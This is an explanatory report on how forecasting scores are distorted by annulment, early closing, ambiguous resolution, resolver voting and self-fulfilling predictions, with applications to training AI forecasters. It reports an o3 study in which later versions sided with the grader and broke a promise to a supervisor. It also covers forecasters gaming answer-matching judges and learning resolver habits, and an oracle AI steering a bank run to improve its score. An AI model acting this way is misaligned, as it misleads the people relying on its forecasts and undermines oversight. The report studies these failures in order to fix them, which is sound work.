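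If the organizer instead annulled 18.5% of the questions regardless of outcome, about 245 yeses would remain among the 815, and the best report would be 30% again. So a high annulment rate does not by itself distort the best report. But yeses and noes must be annulled at equal rates given all the information available to the forecaster, not just overall. If an organizer annuls mostly yeses on political questions and mostly noes on scientific ones, the overall rates may be equal, but a forecaster can still distinguish the two kinds of question and adjust its reports.

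The 18% is the probability of a ceasefire given that the question survives. A forecaster that reports it will be perfectly calibrated on the scored questions, so a calibration check won't reveal the problem. Someone who uses the forecast to learn the chance of a ceasefire gets a number 12 points too low.

Sometimes the organizer wants the probability of an event given that the question isn't annulled. Metaculus runs pairs of conditional questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and whether it will rain tomorrow if it doesn't rain today. Once today's weather is known, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition failed. The best report on each question is therefore the probability of rain tomorrow given its condition, as the organizer intended.

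The worst case is a question that can't realistically resolve to no. Suppose a question asks whether a government has secretly tested a weapon, and the organizer will annul it if no evidence comes out. Then w0 is zero and the best report is 100%, however unlikely the test, because the forecaster is scored only if the answer is yes. Metaculus warns question writers that this pattern creates bad incentives.

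### What Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi do

Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished between "Ambiguous" questions, where the facts are unclear, and "Annulled" questions, where the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. It scores neither, and its competition rules apply the same policy to tournaments with prizes. Forecasters on Metaculus should therefore report the probability of an outcome given that the question is scored.

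Polymarket contracts normally pay $1 for a yes and nothing for a no, so traders read the price as a probability, but contracts sometimes settle at $0.50. Under Polymarket's *Sports Contract Rules*, which cover its US exchange, this happens when a game is canceled with no make-up date. On the main site, each market's own rules cover unusual cases, and disputed markets go to a vote run by UMA, an outside system for deciding outcomes. In UMA's answer key for a tennis final, 0 stands for one player, 1 for the other and 0.5 for "unknown/50-50".

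Settling at one half distorts forecasts even when annulment has nothing to do with the outcome. Under the Brier score, the best report is the average of the recorded outcomes that the forecaster expects, and some of those are now 0.5. If a is the chance of annulment, the best report is

(1 − a)p + a/2.

If an event has a 10% chance and its question has a 20% chance of being annulled and settled at 50%, the best report is 0.08 + 0.10 = 18%. The shift toward 50% is largest for forecasts near 0% or 100% and is zero at 50%. As annulment becomes nearly certain, the best report approaches 50% whatever the forecaster believes about the event. There is some informal evidence that people respond this way. According to Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3*, prices often stabilize around 50 cents when traders expect a 50-50 settlement.

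Kalshi, a US exchange that also sells contracts on events, often settles at the last fair price. Its official terms use this rule for golfers who withdraw before teeing off and for parts of an abandoned football game that can't be decided. A contract priced at c is then worth p·w1 + a·c, because a buyer gets $1 if the event happens and the contract survives, and gets c back if it doesn't survive. If traders set the price equal to that value, then

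c = p·w1 / (1 − a).

The question's chance of survival is 1 − a = p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0, so this is the outcome-weight formula again. Settling at the last price therefore affects the price the same way dropping the question affects a forecast. For the ceasefire question, with its 30% chance, the settlement rules compare as follows:

| What happens to the question | Best report if annulment is unrelated to the outcome (18.5% either way) | Best report if the organizer annuls 50% of yeses and 5% of noes |
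|---|---|---|
| The organizer drops it | 30% | 18% |
| It settles at one half | 34% | 24% |
| It settles at the last fair price | 30% | 18% |

(One half comes closer to the truth in the last column only because the belief was below 50% and the annulments had pushed the report down. If they had pushed it up, settling at one half could have made the error worse.)

Kalshi deliberately annuls some contracts depending on the outcome. Its *Market FAQs* describe "protected" contracts on whether a player will reach a statistical target. If the player takes part in the first half but not after halftime, and hasn't reached the target, the contract goes back to its pregame price. Kalshi therefore annuls only contracts that would have resolved to no. If the player has a 40% chance of reaching the target and a tenth of the failures are annulled this way, the fair price is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.54), or about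 43 cents.

A much larger example was Kalshi's contract on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be out of office by a certain date. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* says that if he left office solely because he died, the contract would settle at the last price before his death. When he died in February 2026, people who had bet on his departure expected $1 per contract but got 39.5 cents. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* puts the trading volume at about $21.7 million.

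The rule exists because US law restricts markets that let people profit from a death, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. But it means the price was never an estimate of the chance that Khamenei would leave office. Suppose a leader has a 5% chance of resigning or being ousted by the deadline and a 10% chance of dying in office. The chance of being out of office is 15%, but the fair price is 0.05 / 0.90, or under 6 cents. Kalshi now settles at the last price before a death by default. According to Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*, the new rule took effect on March 17, 2026, and also lets the exchange use an earlier price if the circumstances leading to the death had already affected trading.

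Khamenei left office, but the exchange recorded neither a yes nor a no, so a developer who trains a model on questions like this has to decide what the outcome was.

### The time-weighted Brier score

Early closing produces unequal weights even when no question is annulled. Good Judgment Open calculates a Brier score for each day a forecaster has a standing forecast. It averages these scores, subtracts the crowd's average and multiplies the difference by the forecaster's participation rate, the share of the question's days on which they had a forecast. A question about whether something will happen "before" a certain date closes as soon as it happens. If a 100-day question closes after 10 days, a forecaster who had a forecast from the first day has a participation rate of 100%, so each of those 10 days counts ten times as much as it would have if the question had stayed open for all 100.

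Sempere and Lawsen prove that this score is not proper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question runs for a year and ends in a no. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole question, so w1 is 1. If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52, so w0 is about 0.038. The best report is

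0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.038) = 74%.

Lower scores are better, and the honest report of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, compared with 0.026 for the report of 74%. Subtracting the crowd's score does not change which report is best.

The distortion grows as the early window shrinks relative to the whole question. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance afterwards, the best report for that day is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% because they put 1 into their formula instead of 1%. They point out that the flaw would have strongly affected a question asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis about a nuclear exchange within two years. An accurate forecast would have been especially valuable then.

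As evidence that the flaw affects people, Sempere and Lawsen cite a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before April 23, 2021. The crowd's forecast started much too high, which the score rewards, and then fell along a different path from the one that the passage of time alone would have produced. This is weak evidence because it is a single question, and Prayut was facing mass protests, so the crowd may honestly have overestimated the danger to him. Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone inflated their forecasts on purpose. People may have learned from their scores, or those who happened to start high may have risen in the rankings.

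Some forecasters do distort their forecasts deliberately, though. On CSET-Foretell, a forecaster in the top 1% commented on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against a big technology company before January 2025. He wrote that he would get a lot of points for a yes, and a no could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his forecasts anymore. In the formula, he had set his own w0 close to zero, which no scoring rule can prevent.

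### The warning about strong optimization

Sempere and Lawsen also considered how the flaw might affect algorithms that combine many people's forecasts. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament that used a score with the same flaw. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, from which the company Good Judgment grew. Its method included "extremizing" the crowd's forecast, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. Extremizing can be a legitimate correction, but a time-weighted score can also reward it when it makes the forecast worse.

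Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. Under the time-weighted score, where lower is better, an exaggerated forecast of 75% has an expected score of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for the honest 60%. Under the ordinary Brier score, the honest forecast does better, with 0.240 against 0.263. A program that tunes its settings on past scores would arrive at 75% even if nobody had worked out why it scores better. Sempere and Lawsen wrote that under "strong optimization pressure" they would expect many such patterns to be found and exploited.

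They doubt that this decided the tournament and guess that it had little effect on the project's findings about extremizing. They think the flaw could have given the project an advantage of perhaps 10% to 20%, while its best forecasters reportedly beat the other teams by 35% to 72%. Good Judgment told them that it had already pointed out the flaw to IARPA, but that the other participants had voted not to correct it.

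Good Judgment Open doesn't appear to have corrected it either. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* was last updated in August 2023, two years after the proof, and still describes the same calculation and the same practice of closing "before" questions once the event occurs. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that its Superforecasters' private platform uses a proper score.

The repair is to fix each day's weight in advance. If a question closes after 10 of its 100 scheduled days, those 10 days should count for 10%, exactly as they would have if the event had not happened. In the two-week example, both weights are then 2/52, they cancel, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the idea by treating every day as a separate question. It gives a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close and keeps those days in the average. Without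 this, it notes, forecasters could game a question about a new Moon landing before 2030 by starting near 100% and coming down later. (Metaculus calls the repair "score truncation", whereas Sempere and Lawsen call it *not* truncating the participation rate.)

Forecasters find the repaired score annoying because someone who confidently predicts an event that then happens in the first week gets very few points. Many would like Metaculus to backdate the closing instead, but Metaculus refuses when the timing of the event affects the outcome, because backdating would bring back the unequal weights.

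### Early closing and filtering in training data

Outcome-based training usually scores each forecast separately, so it doesn't involve a participation rate. But the choice of training examples can recreate the same flaw. Ye and colleagues trained on several dates per event, and other developers may do the same. Suppose a developer picks four random dates from the period when each question was open. If the event in the two-week example happens, all four dates fall in the first two weeks. If it doesn't happen, an average of only 0.15 of the four dates fall in those weeks. Among training examples from those two weeks, 74% will therefore resolve yes, and a well-trained model will learn to forecast 74%. Picking dates at a fixed spacing, such as every Monday while the question is open, avoids this, provided that every example counts equally.

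A developer can also bias the sample by collecting questions before their deadlines. Among questions that ask whether something will happen by December, nearly all of those already resolved in June resolved yes. The remedy is to wait until the deadline has passed and then include every question, regardless of when it resolved.

Developers also discard some questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on yes-or-no questions made from news events. A separate resolver determined each outcome from articles published after the forecast date, and the team excluded questions that could not be resolved unambiguously. That left 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, a total of 8,041. Of the training questions, 27% resolved to yes.

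Excluding unclear questions is sensible, since a wrong label is bad for training too. It has the same effect as annulment, however, and could bias a model in either direction:

- If unclear cases are mostly events that half happened, like the partial truce, the filter removes more yeses than noes, and the model learns probabilities that are too low.
- If news articles report events but rarely report that nothing occurred, a resolver may find clear evidence for a yes and only silence for a no. Suppose events of some type happen 20% of the time, and the filter keeps 95% of the yeses and 70% of the noes. The model then learns to say 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.56), or 25%.

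Training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, and Turtel and colleagues show that their models learned this fairly well. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier score as the reward and to 0.043 with the log score, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often. These are real improvements on questions that passed the filter. But the test questions went through the same filter as the training data, so a model that had absorbed a bias from it would still look well calibrated on them. The study also used the same filtered data for all five rewards, so comparing them can't show the filter's effect. The formula predicts a bias from filtering, but that bias has not been measured in these models.

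The share of excluded questions limits how large the overall bias can be. If the filter had removed 5% of questions, for example, the share of yeses before filtering would have been between 26% (if all the excluded ones were noes) and 31% (if all were yeses). That range is modest, but the exclusions probably aren't spread evenly. On topics such as covert operations or private negotiations, a filter might remove half of the questions, and the learned probabilities could be far off.

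### Counting the questions that drop out

A developer could measure the bias by paying people to investigate a random sample of the excluded questions. If the filter turns out to keep half of the yeses and 95% of the noes, each surviving yes should count double and each surviving no about 1.05 times. In the ceasefire example, that restores the odds of 30 to 70 and makes 30% the best report again. The correction depends on having accurate rates for each kind of question, and the investigators won't be able to find the answers to some of the excluded questions either.

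Another fix is to make "annulled" a third outcome that the forecaster must predict. Every question then has the same weight, and the multi-option Brier score is proper. Polymarket does something similar in sports where ties are common, by selling a separate contract on a draw. It uses the 50-cent rule only in sports where a tie would be unexpected.

On the ceasefire question, the honest forecast would be 15% yes, 66.5% no and 18.5% annulled. This is more informative than a bare 18%, because it includes the probability that the organizer won't decide the question. But the reader still can't work out the 30% chance of a ceasefire from these three numbers. They are consistent with any chance from 15%, if none of the annulled cases involved a ceasefire, to 33.5%, if all of them did. The forecaster's own estimate may well be the correct 30%, but unless someone establishes what happened in the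 annulled cases, no score based on the recorded outcomes can reward it for reporting that estimate.

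## Ambiguous resolution criteria and the judge who applies them

A question can resolve without dispute even though the recorded outcome isn't the event the asker meant, in which case assumption 2 fails. The scoring rule is still proper, but the forecaster now maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability that the resolver will say yes.

Suppose a hospital manager wants to buy a new insulin pump and asks whether the company will launch it by June. There is a 60% chance that the pump will be on sale by then, and a further 25% chance that the company will have announced a launch but not started selling. The resolution criteria mention only an announcement, so a resolver who reads them literally will say yes with a probability of 85%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who reports 85% expects a score of 0.1275, while one who reports 60% expects 0.19.

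For the manager's purposes, 85% is 25 points too high, and as with annulled questions, a calibration check won't reveal the problem.

More generally, let p be the probability of the event in the asker's sense. Let a be the chance that the resolver says yes if the event happens, and b the chance that the resolver says yes if it doesn't. The best report is

pa + (1 − p)b.

In the pump example, a = 1 and b = 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. The formula also covers plain mistakes, which matter most for rare events. If a resolver randomly gets 2% of questions backwards, the best report for an event with a 1% chance is about 3%.

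### Forecasting the ruling, hunting for misread wording, and swaying the resolver

A forecaster that reports 85% on the pump question is honestly answering the question as written. The score gives it no extra credit for explaining that 25 of those percentage points come from launches with no pumps to sell.

A forecaster that can choose its questions has a reason to look for badly worded ones. For example, a crowd that has read only the title of a question about insulin pumps might forecast 60% when the full criteria justify a forecast 25 points higher or lower. A forecaster that has read the criteria then expects to beat the crowd's Brier score by 0.0625, even if it knows nothing about insulin pumps. It would expect the same gain if its research on the subject showed that the crowd was 25 points too low.

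If a forecaster can persuade the resolver, raising the chance of a yes ruling from 85% to 95%, its expected Brier score improves from 0.1275 to 0.0475, assuming it reports the true probability in each case.

Traders on prediction markets often have to forecast rulings. In November 2025, they bet on when the US government shutdown would end, under rules that relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. According to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't change until the next day, so people who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

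There is also evidence that traders look for contract wording that others have misread. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Kalshi let people bet on who would "officially" lead Venezuela on June 1. Most traders favored the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez. Mint, an Indian newspaper that carries Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that a user wrote on Kalshi's forum on March 16 about finding a "serious mispricing opportunity". The next day, the same user told a Kalshi employee that the rules didn't make clear who qualified. On April 15, Kalshi announced that Maduro would win if the contract expired that day, because Venezuelan institutions still recognized him as the constitutional president. The price of Maduro contracts surged.

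Kalshi replied that it applies its existing rules, and that traders can't profit from reporting an ambiguity because they can't predict what the clarification will say. That doesn't quite follow, since a trader doesn't need to be certain. Someone who bought a contract at 10 cents gains on average from asking for a clarification if it has more than a 10% chance of settling the matter in their favor.

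Outcome-based training rewards a model for forecasting how the judge will rule on every question. The model gets no practice at looking for questions whose wording other forecasters have misread, because it doesn't choose its questions or compete with a crowd. A model that trades on a live market can choose its questions and compete with other traders.

### How UMA token holders settle Polymarket disputes

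On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless somebody challenges it in time. A first challenge can restart the process with a new proposal. A later one can send the question to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens, weighted by how many they hold.

Disputes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 across 185,550 questions, and Polymarket told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. Many disputes are also routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the challenges it studied arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early.

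UMA fines voters who vote with the minority, and says this pushes voters toward the correct outcome. But the fine also gives them a reason to guess how others will vote. A voter with no bet on the question who thinks the right answer is no, but expects most votes to be yes, does better by voting yes. Liu and colleagues point out that once a vote is final, the winning side defines the correct outcome, and no independent check remains.

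Some UMA voters have bet on the outcomes they judge. The Journal linked at least 60% of voters active over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money.

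These figures show that voters had the opportunity to sway outcomes, but not how often they took it. A dispute counts toward the one in five even if the only voter with a stake in the outcome held only a few tokens. The concentration of votes is more worrying, because a few large holders can decide a result.

One voter, who goes by "Scout", admitted to the Journal that he routinely bet on the disputes he was judging. He denied trying to bring about blatantly wrong rulings and argued that voters without bets spend five minutes at most on their research. He has a point that a bet encourages more research, but it also gives him a financial reason to find the evidence for one side more convincing.

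The strongest evidence of manipulation comes from a March 2025 contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Its trading volume was about $7 million. Liu and colleagues say there was no qualifying agreement, yet the vote on how to resolve the contract ended in a yes. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), a single actor cast 25% of the votes. When a question is nearly settled, contracts on the side that appears to be losing cost very little, so someone who buys them at 3 cents and then wins the vote makes 97 cents on each.

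### Contracts that turned on a word or a date

In 2025, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and other outlets called it a suit, but some traders said it lacked a tie and the pieces didn't match. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how traders disputed both a proposed yes and a proposed no before UMA's voters settled on no. The losing side accused the voters of bias, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation. Even a forecaster who knew weeks ahead exactly what Zelensky would wear would have had to guess whether UMA's voters would call it a suit.

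Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last week of May but disclosed the sale only on June 1. Trading was still open because of a dispute, and some people bought yes contracts after reading the disclosure. Polymarket then clarified that the disclosure had come too late, because neither the company nor a credible report had confirmed the sale before the deadline. The yes price fell below one cent. Mint reports that 1,838 accounts had bet a total of $3.8 million on a sale.

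Polymarket veterans defended the decision. The platform had also refused to consider information from after the deadline in earlier disputes, and the veterans argued that some bets might otherwise never settle. The rule is reasonable, but it gave traders who knew Polymarket's precedents an advantage over traders who knew that the sale had happened.

Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl in February 2026, and they settled them differently. She danced and mouthed lyrics during Bad Bunny's halftime show, without a microphone. *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026) reports that Polymarket resolved its contract to yes. Under Kalshi's rules, dancing without singing didn't count, but Kalshi decided that it was unclear whether she had sung. It settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. Under the Brier score,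 a forecaster who foresaw both settlements should have reported 100% for Polymarket's contract and 26% for Kalshi's.

Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications like the one on Strategy, about one for every 120 questions. Most came after Polymarket had opened the question to proposals but before anyone had proposed an outcome. If developers train a model on old questions by giving it their final text and asking it to forecast from an earlier date, the text may include a clarification that didn't exist on that date and reveal part of the ruling.

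### Models that write, resolve and check the questions

Developers who need tens of thousands of training questions can't hold a vote on each one, so they often use other language models to write and resolve the questions.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used models to write 1,499 questions from news articles and company reports, and to resolve them a few months later. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled on each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also ruled when they disagreed. An expert then carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions and found four errors. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two questions should have had no answer. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of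 1.6% to 9.8%.

A forecaster can learn more from a resolver's consistent habits than from random errors, from which it can learn only to avoid extreme probabilities. The Gemini copies acting as resolvers had such habits. They would not have annulled any questions, and they tended to accept the text in Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) found that three smaller models resolving Kalshi questions also had a habit of treating a lack of evidence as evidence for a no. For example, all three answered no when asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He had, but none of the ten articles they received mentioned it. If a resolver misses a fifth of events of some kind because few articles cover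 them, a forecaster trained on its rulings scores best by reporting 40% when the true chance is 50%.

No published experiment has tested whether trained forecasters learn their resolver's habits, though they would probably learn any habit that is consistent enough. The closest evidence concerns question writers. Chandak and colleagues found that the model that wrote their questions gave away the answer in the background text in 40% of samples. Training on these questions without removing the leaks could make the forecaster worse, which they attribute to the forecaster learning a shortcut.

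A model in training can't influence a resolver that decided the outcome before training began and never sees the forecasts. But on open-ended questions, another model has to read the forecaster's answer and decide whether it means the same as the reference answer, which developers call *answer matching*. This is necessary because a correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton", but it also lets the forecaster's wording affect the ruling.

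Suppose one candidate has a 40% chance of becoming prime minister and another has a 30% chance. With the reward that Chandak and colleagues settled on, which adds a point for a correct answer, naming the first candidate with 40% confidence earns 0.4 + 0.4² = 0.56 on average. If the matching model also accepts "either of the two", that answer with 70% confidence earns 0.7 + 0.7² = 1.19 on average. Training would reinforce such answers if the forecaster produced them and the matching model accepted them.

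Chandak and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to match answers during training and a larger one, Llama-4-Scout, for the final tests. The two agreed on about 97% of answers, and in manual checks the small model was right at least 95% of the time. Using different models is a good precaution, because a forecaster that learned to exploit one model's errors might fail with the other. The high agreement suggests that the forecaster did not exploit such errors on a large scale, although the two models can share a weakness.

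### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

A model could also learn to think about what its grader wants, and act on that even when its users want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in one reinforcement learning run and given no safety training.

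When a model's grader and its users prefer the same output, the output doesn't show whose preferences the model follows. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained models to hold false beliefs about conflicting preferences. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The model is following the grader's supposed preference if both copies write code with the quotation marks attributed to the grader.

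Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the choices changed much less over the run. So a general increase in responsiveness to what the versions read doesn't fully explain the shift toward the grader.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did:

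| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept or broke its promise depending largely on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify a report.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was weaker on some tasks, and none of them involved forecasting. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that follows its beliefs about the grader against its developer's wishes. If a forecaster had this tendency and believed the resolver reads criteria literally, it might give the hospital manager a forecast of 85% even if she had made clear she only cared about pumps she could buy.

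Training on forecasts may produce the tendency to reason about the grader less readily than training on programming tasks. A programming model often has access to the tests that will grade its code, and sometimes it can change them. A formula scores a yes-or-no forecast against a stored answer, so reasoning about the grader helps only if it helps predict that answer. But a forecasting model can also learn a resolver's habits by fitting past rulings, without reasoning about a grader at all. Even if a model shows no sign of such reasoning, its forecasts may therefore predict the resolver's ruling rather than the event the asker meant.

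Researchers could adapt the method by giving two copies of a forecaster opposite beliefs about how literally the resolver reads the criteria, then asking both for the chance that the pump will be on sale. If their answers differed, the forecasts would depend on the resolver. Nobody has published such a test.

### Tighter wording

Adams, a lawyer, advises platforms to define key terms, name the evidence that decides the question and explain in advance how they will handle ambiguity. This would have helped with the Zelensky contract, where people disagreed about the meaning of one word. But Kalshi's rules did define a performance, and people then argued about whether Cardi B had sung. A precise rule can also cause problems. The shutdown contract left little doubt about which website would decide the outcome, but that website was updated a day late.

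Wen and colleagues tested how well language models can predict disputes from a contract's wording. They gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket contracts, half of which traders later disputed. The best model classified 57% of the contracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes mostly come from messy events and conflicting reports. However, they used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may notice problems in the wording that these missed.

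Researchers can also leave out questions with unclear criteria. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of betting by language models, excludes a Kalshi market because the leading AI rankings can disagree on a given day, so the outcome depended on which ranking Kalshi chose. Excluding such questions makes the results cleaner, but it can introduce the same bias as annulling them.

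### Several independent resolvers

If three resolvers are each right 82% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is right about 91% of the time. Kota's three models were each right 81% to 82% of the time on 1,189 Kalshi questions, but their majority vote was right only 82.9% of the time, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 83.4%. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, partly because Kota gave them all the same articles. When a fact was missing from those articles, it misled all three. Resolvers that search separately might do better.

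Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because some models dropped correct answers when others argued confidently for wrong ones.

Agreement is more useful for deciding which questions a person should check. When Kota's models were unanimous and confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Bosse and colleagues' three Gemini copies disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions. Their expert needed 13 minutes per question, so a person could check those 131 in about 28 hours, compared with about 325 hours for the full set. But this approach misses any error that all the resolvers make, and a forecaster can learn those errors most easily.

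The main problem with UMA's votes is money. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported that in August 2025 UMA decided to accept proposals on Polymarket questions only from approved users. That should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes. OpenZeppelin, which checks the security of blockchain software, describes a newer UMA contract for Polymarket that still sends disputes to the token holders.

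Liu and colleagues propose a second stage, in which anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can put down a deposit to request a trusted review. Voters who backed a wrong outcome would lose the tokens they had pledged. The system would accept a dispute only if controlling the vote required pledging at least as much as an attacker could gain, and they prove that manipulation is then unprofitable. In simulations with real Polymarket data and their middle estimate of voters' costs, 99% of accepted disputes needed no more than about $120 in rewards for voters. The proof assumes that the reviewers decide correctly. The design also doesn't address a literal reading that everyone accepts, like the one in the pump example.

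### Model judges fixed in advance

a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an investment firm, suggests letting a language model rule on each contract. The platform would publish the exact version of the model and its instructions before trading starts, so nobody could change the rules later. The model wouldn't hold UMA tokens or place bets. (Somebody could still plant false stories in the sources it reads.)

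Such a judge would often agree with UMA's voters. Wen and colleagues asked five models to rule on 259 disputed contracts, using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model matched UMA's ruling 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%. But these figures measure how well the models reproduce UMA's rulings, so a model that repeated a bad ruling would get credit for it. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often a judge that always answered no would have matched UMA's rulings.

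a16z crypto argues that a judge doesn't have to be perfect as long as it is predictable, because traders can allow for its quirks. That is true for traders, but the asker may still get the answer to a different question. The hospital manager's resolver was perfectly predictable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related concern about a US judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Doing so assumes that the word has one correct meaning and that the model can supply it, whereas a judge would normally compare several definitions and give reasons for choosing one.

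When the judge is a fixed model, anyone with access to that model and its instructions can also show it thousands of invented news reports and record which ones lead it to resolve a question yes. A developer could train a forecaster on these rulings. The forecaster would then become very good at predicting the judge, and its Brier score would improve even if it had learned nothing new about the world.

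A developer can measure the gap between rulings and events by having people investigate a random sample of resolved questions with the asker's purpose in mind. This gives estimates of a and b, the chances of a yes when the event did and didn't happen. If the forecaster reports q, the probability of the event itself is

(q − b) / (a − b).

With a report of 85%, a = 1 and b = 0.625, this recovers the manager's 60%. But if the sample is small and the developer estimates b at 0.5, the result is 70%.

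## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Assumption 4, that the forecaster cannot influence the event, fails when people read a forecast and act on it. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads, and a forecast that a bank will collapse can make depositors withdraw their money. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy listed the assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most work on scoring rules still relies on it. Without it, a strictly proper scoring rule can give its best expected score to a forecast that the forecaster knows to be wrong. The forecaster only has to publish a number. (Interfering with the event by other means is a separate problem.)

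Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modeled yes-or-no events and showed that proper scoring rules can give forecasters an incentive to influence events through their predictions. The paper also proposed scoring rules that use audits to remove this incentive. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) developed a much more general theory in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They were interested in "oracle AI", a proposal to make powerful AI safer by building systems that only make predictions and don't pursue goals of their own. An oracle rewarded with a proper scoring rule may still have an incentive to steer events through its answers.

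### Several accurate forecasts for one event

Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster publishes the forecast p. If nobody reacts to forecasts, f(p) is the same for every p, and honest reporting gives the best expected score. If people do react, f(p) varies with p, and a forecast is accurate only if it is a fixed point, meaning f(p) = p.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' main example, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

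f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these are the fixed points. A forecast of 10% keeps most depositors calm, so the chance of a run is 10%, while a forecast of 90% frightens them enough to make the chance 90%. The table adds the two most extreme forecasts. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
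|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that published only accurate forecasts could still choose among 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier score makes 10% and 90% equally good and 60% much worse, although depositors would surely prefer 60% to 90%. To get the best expected Brier score, the AI should announce that a run is certain. That forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the expected score is better than for any of the accurate forecasts. Under the log score, which has no upper limit on the penalty for false certainty, the best forecast is about 97%, and the chance of a run is then about 94%.

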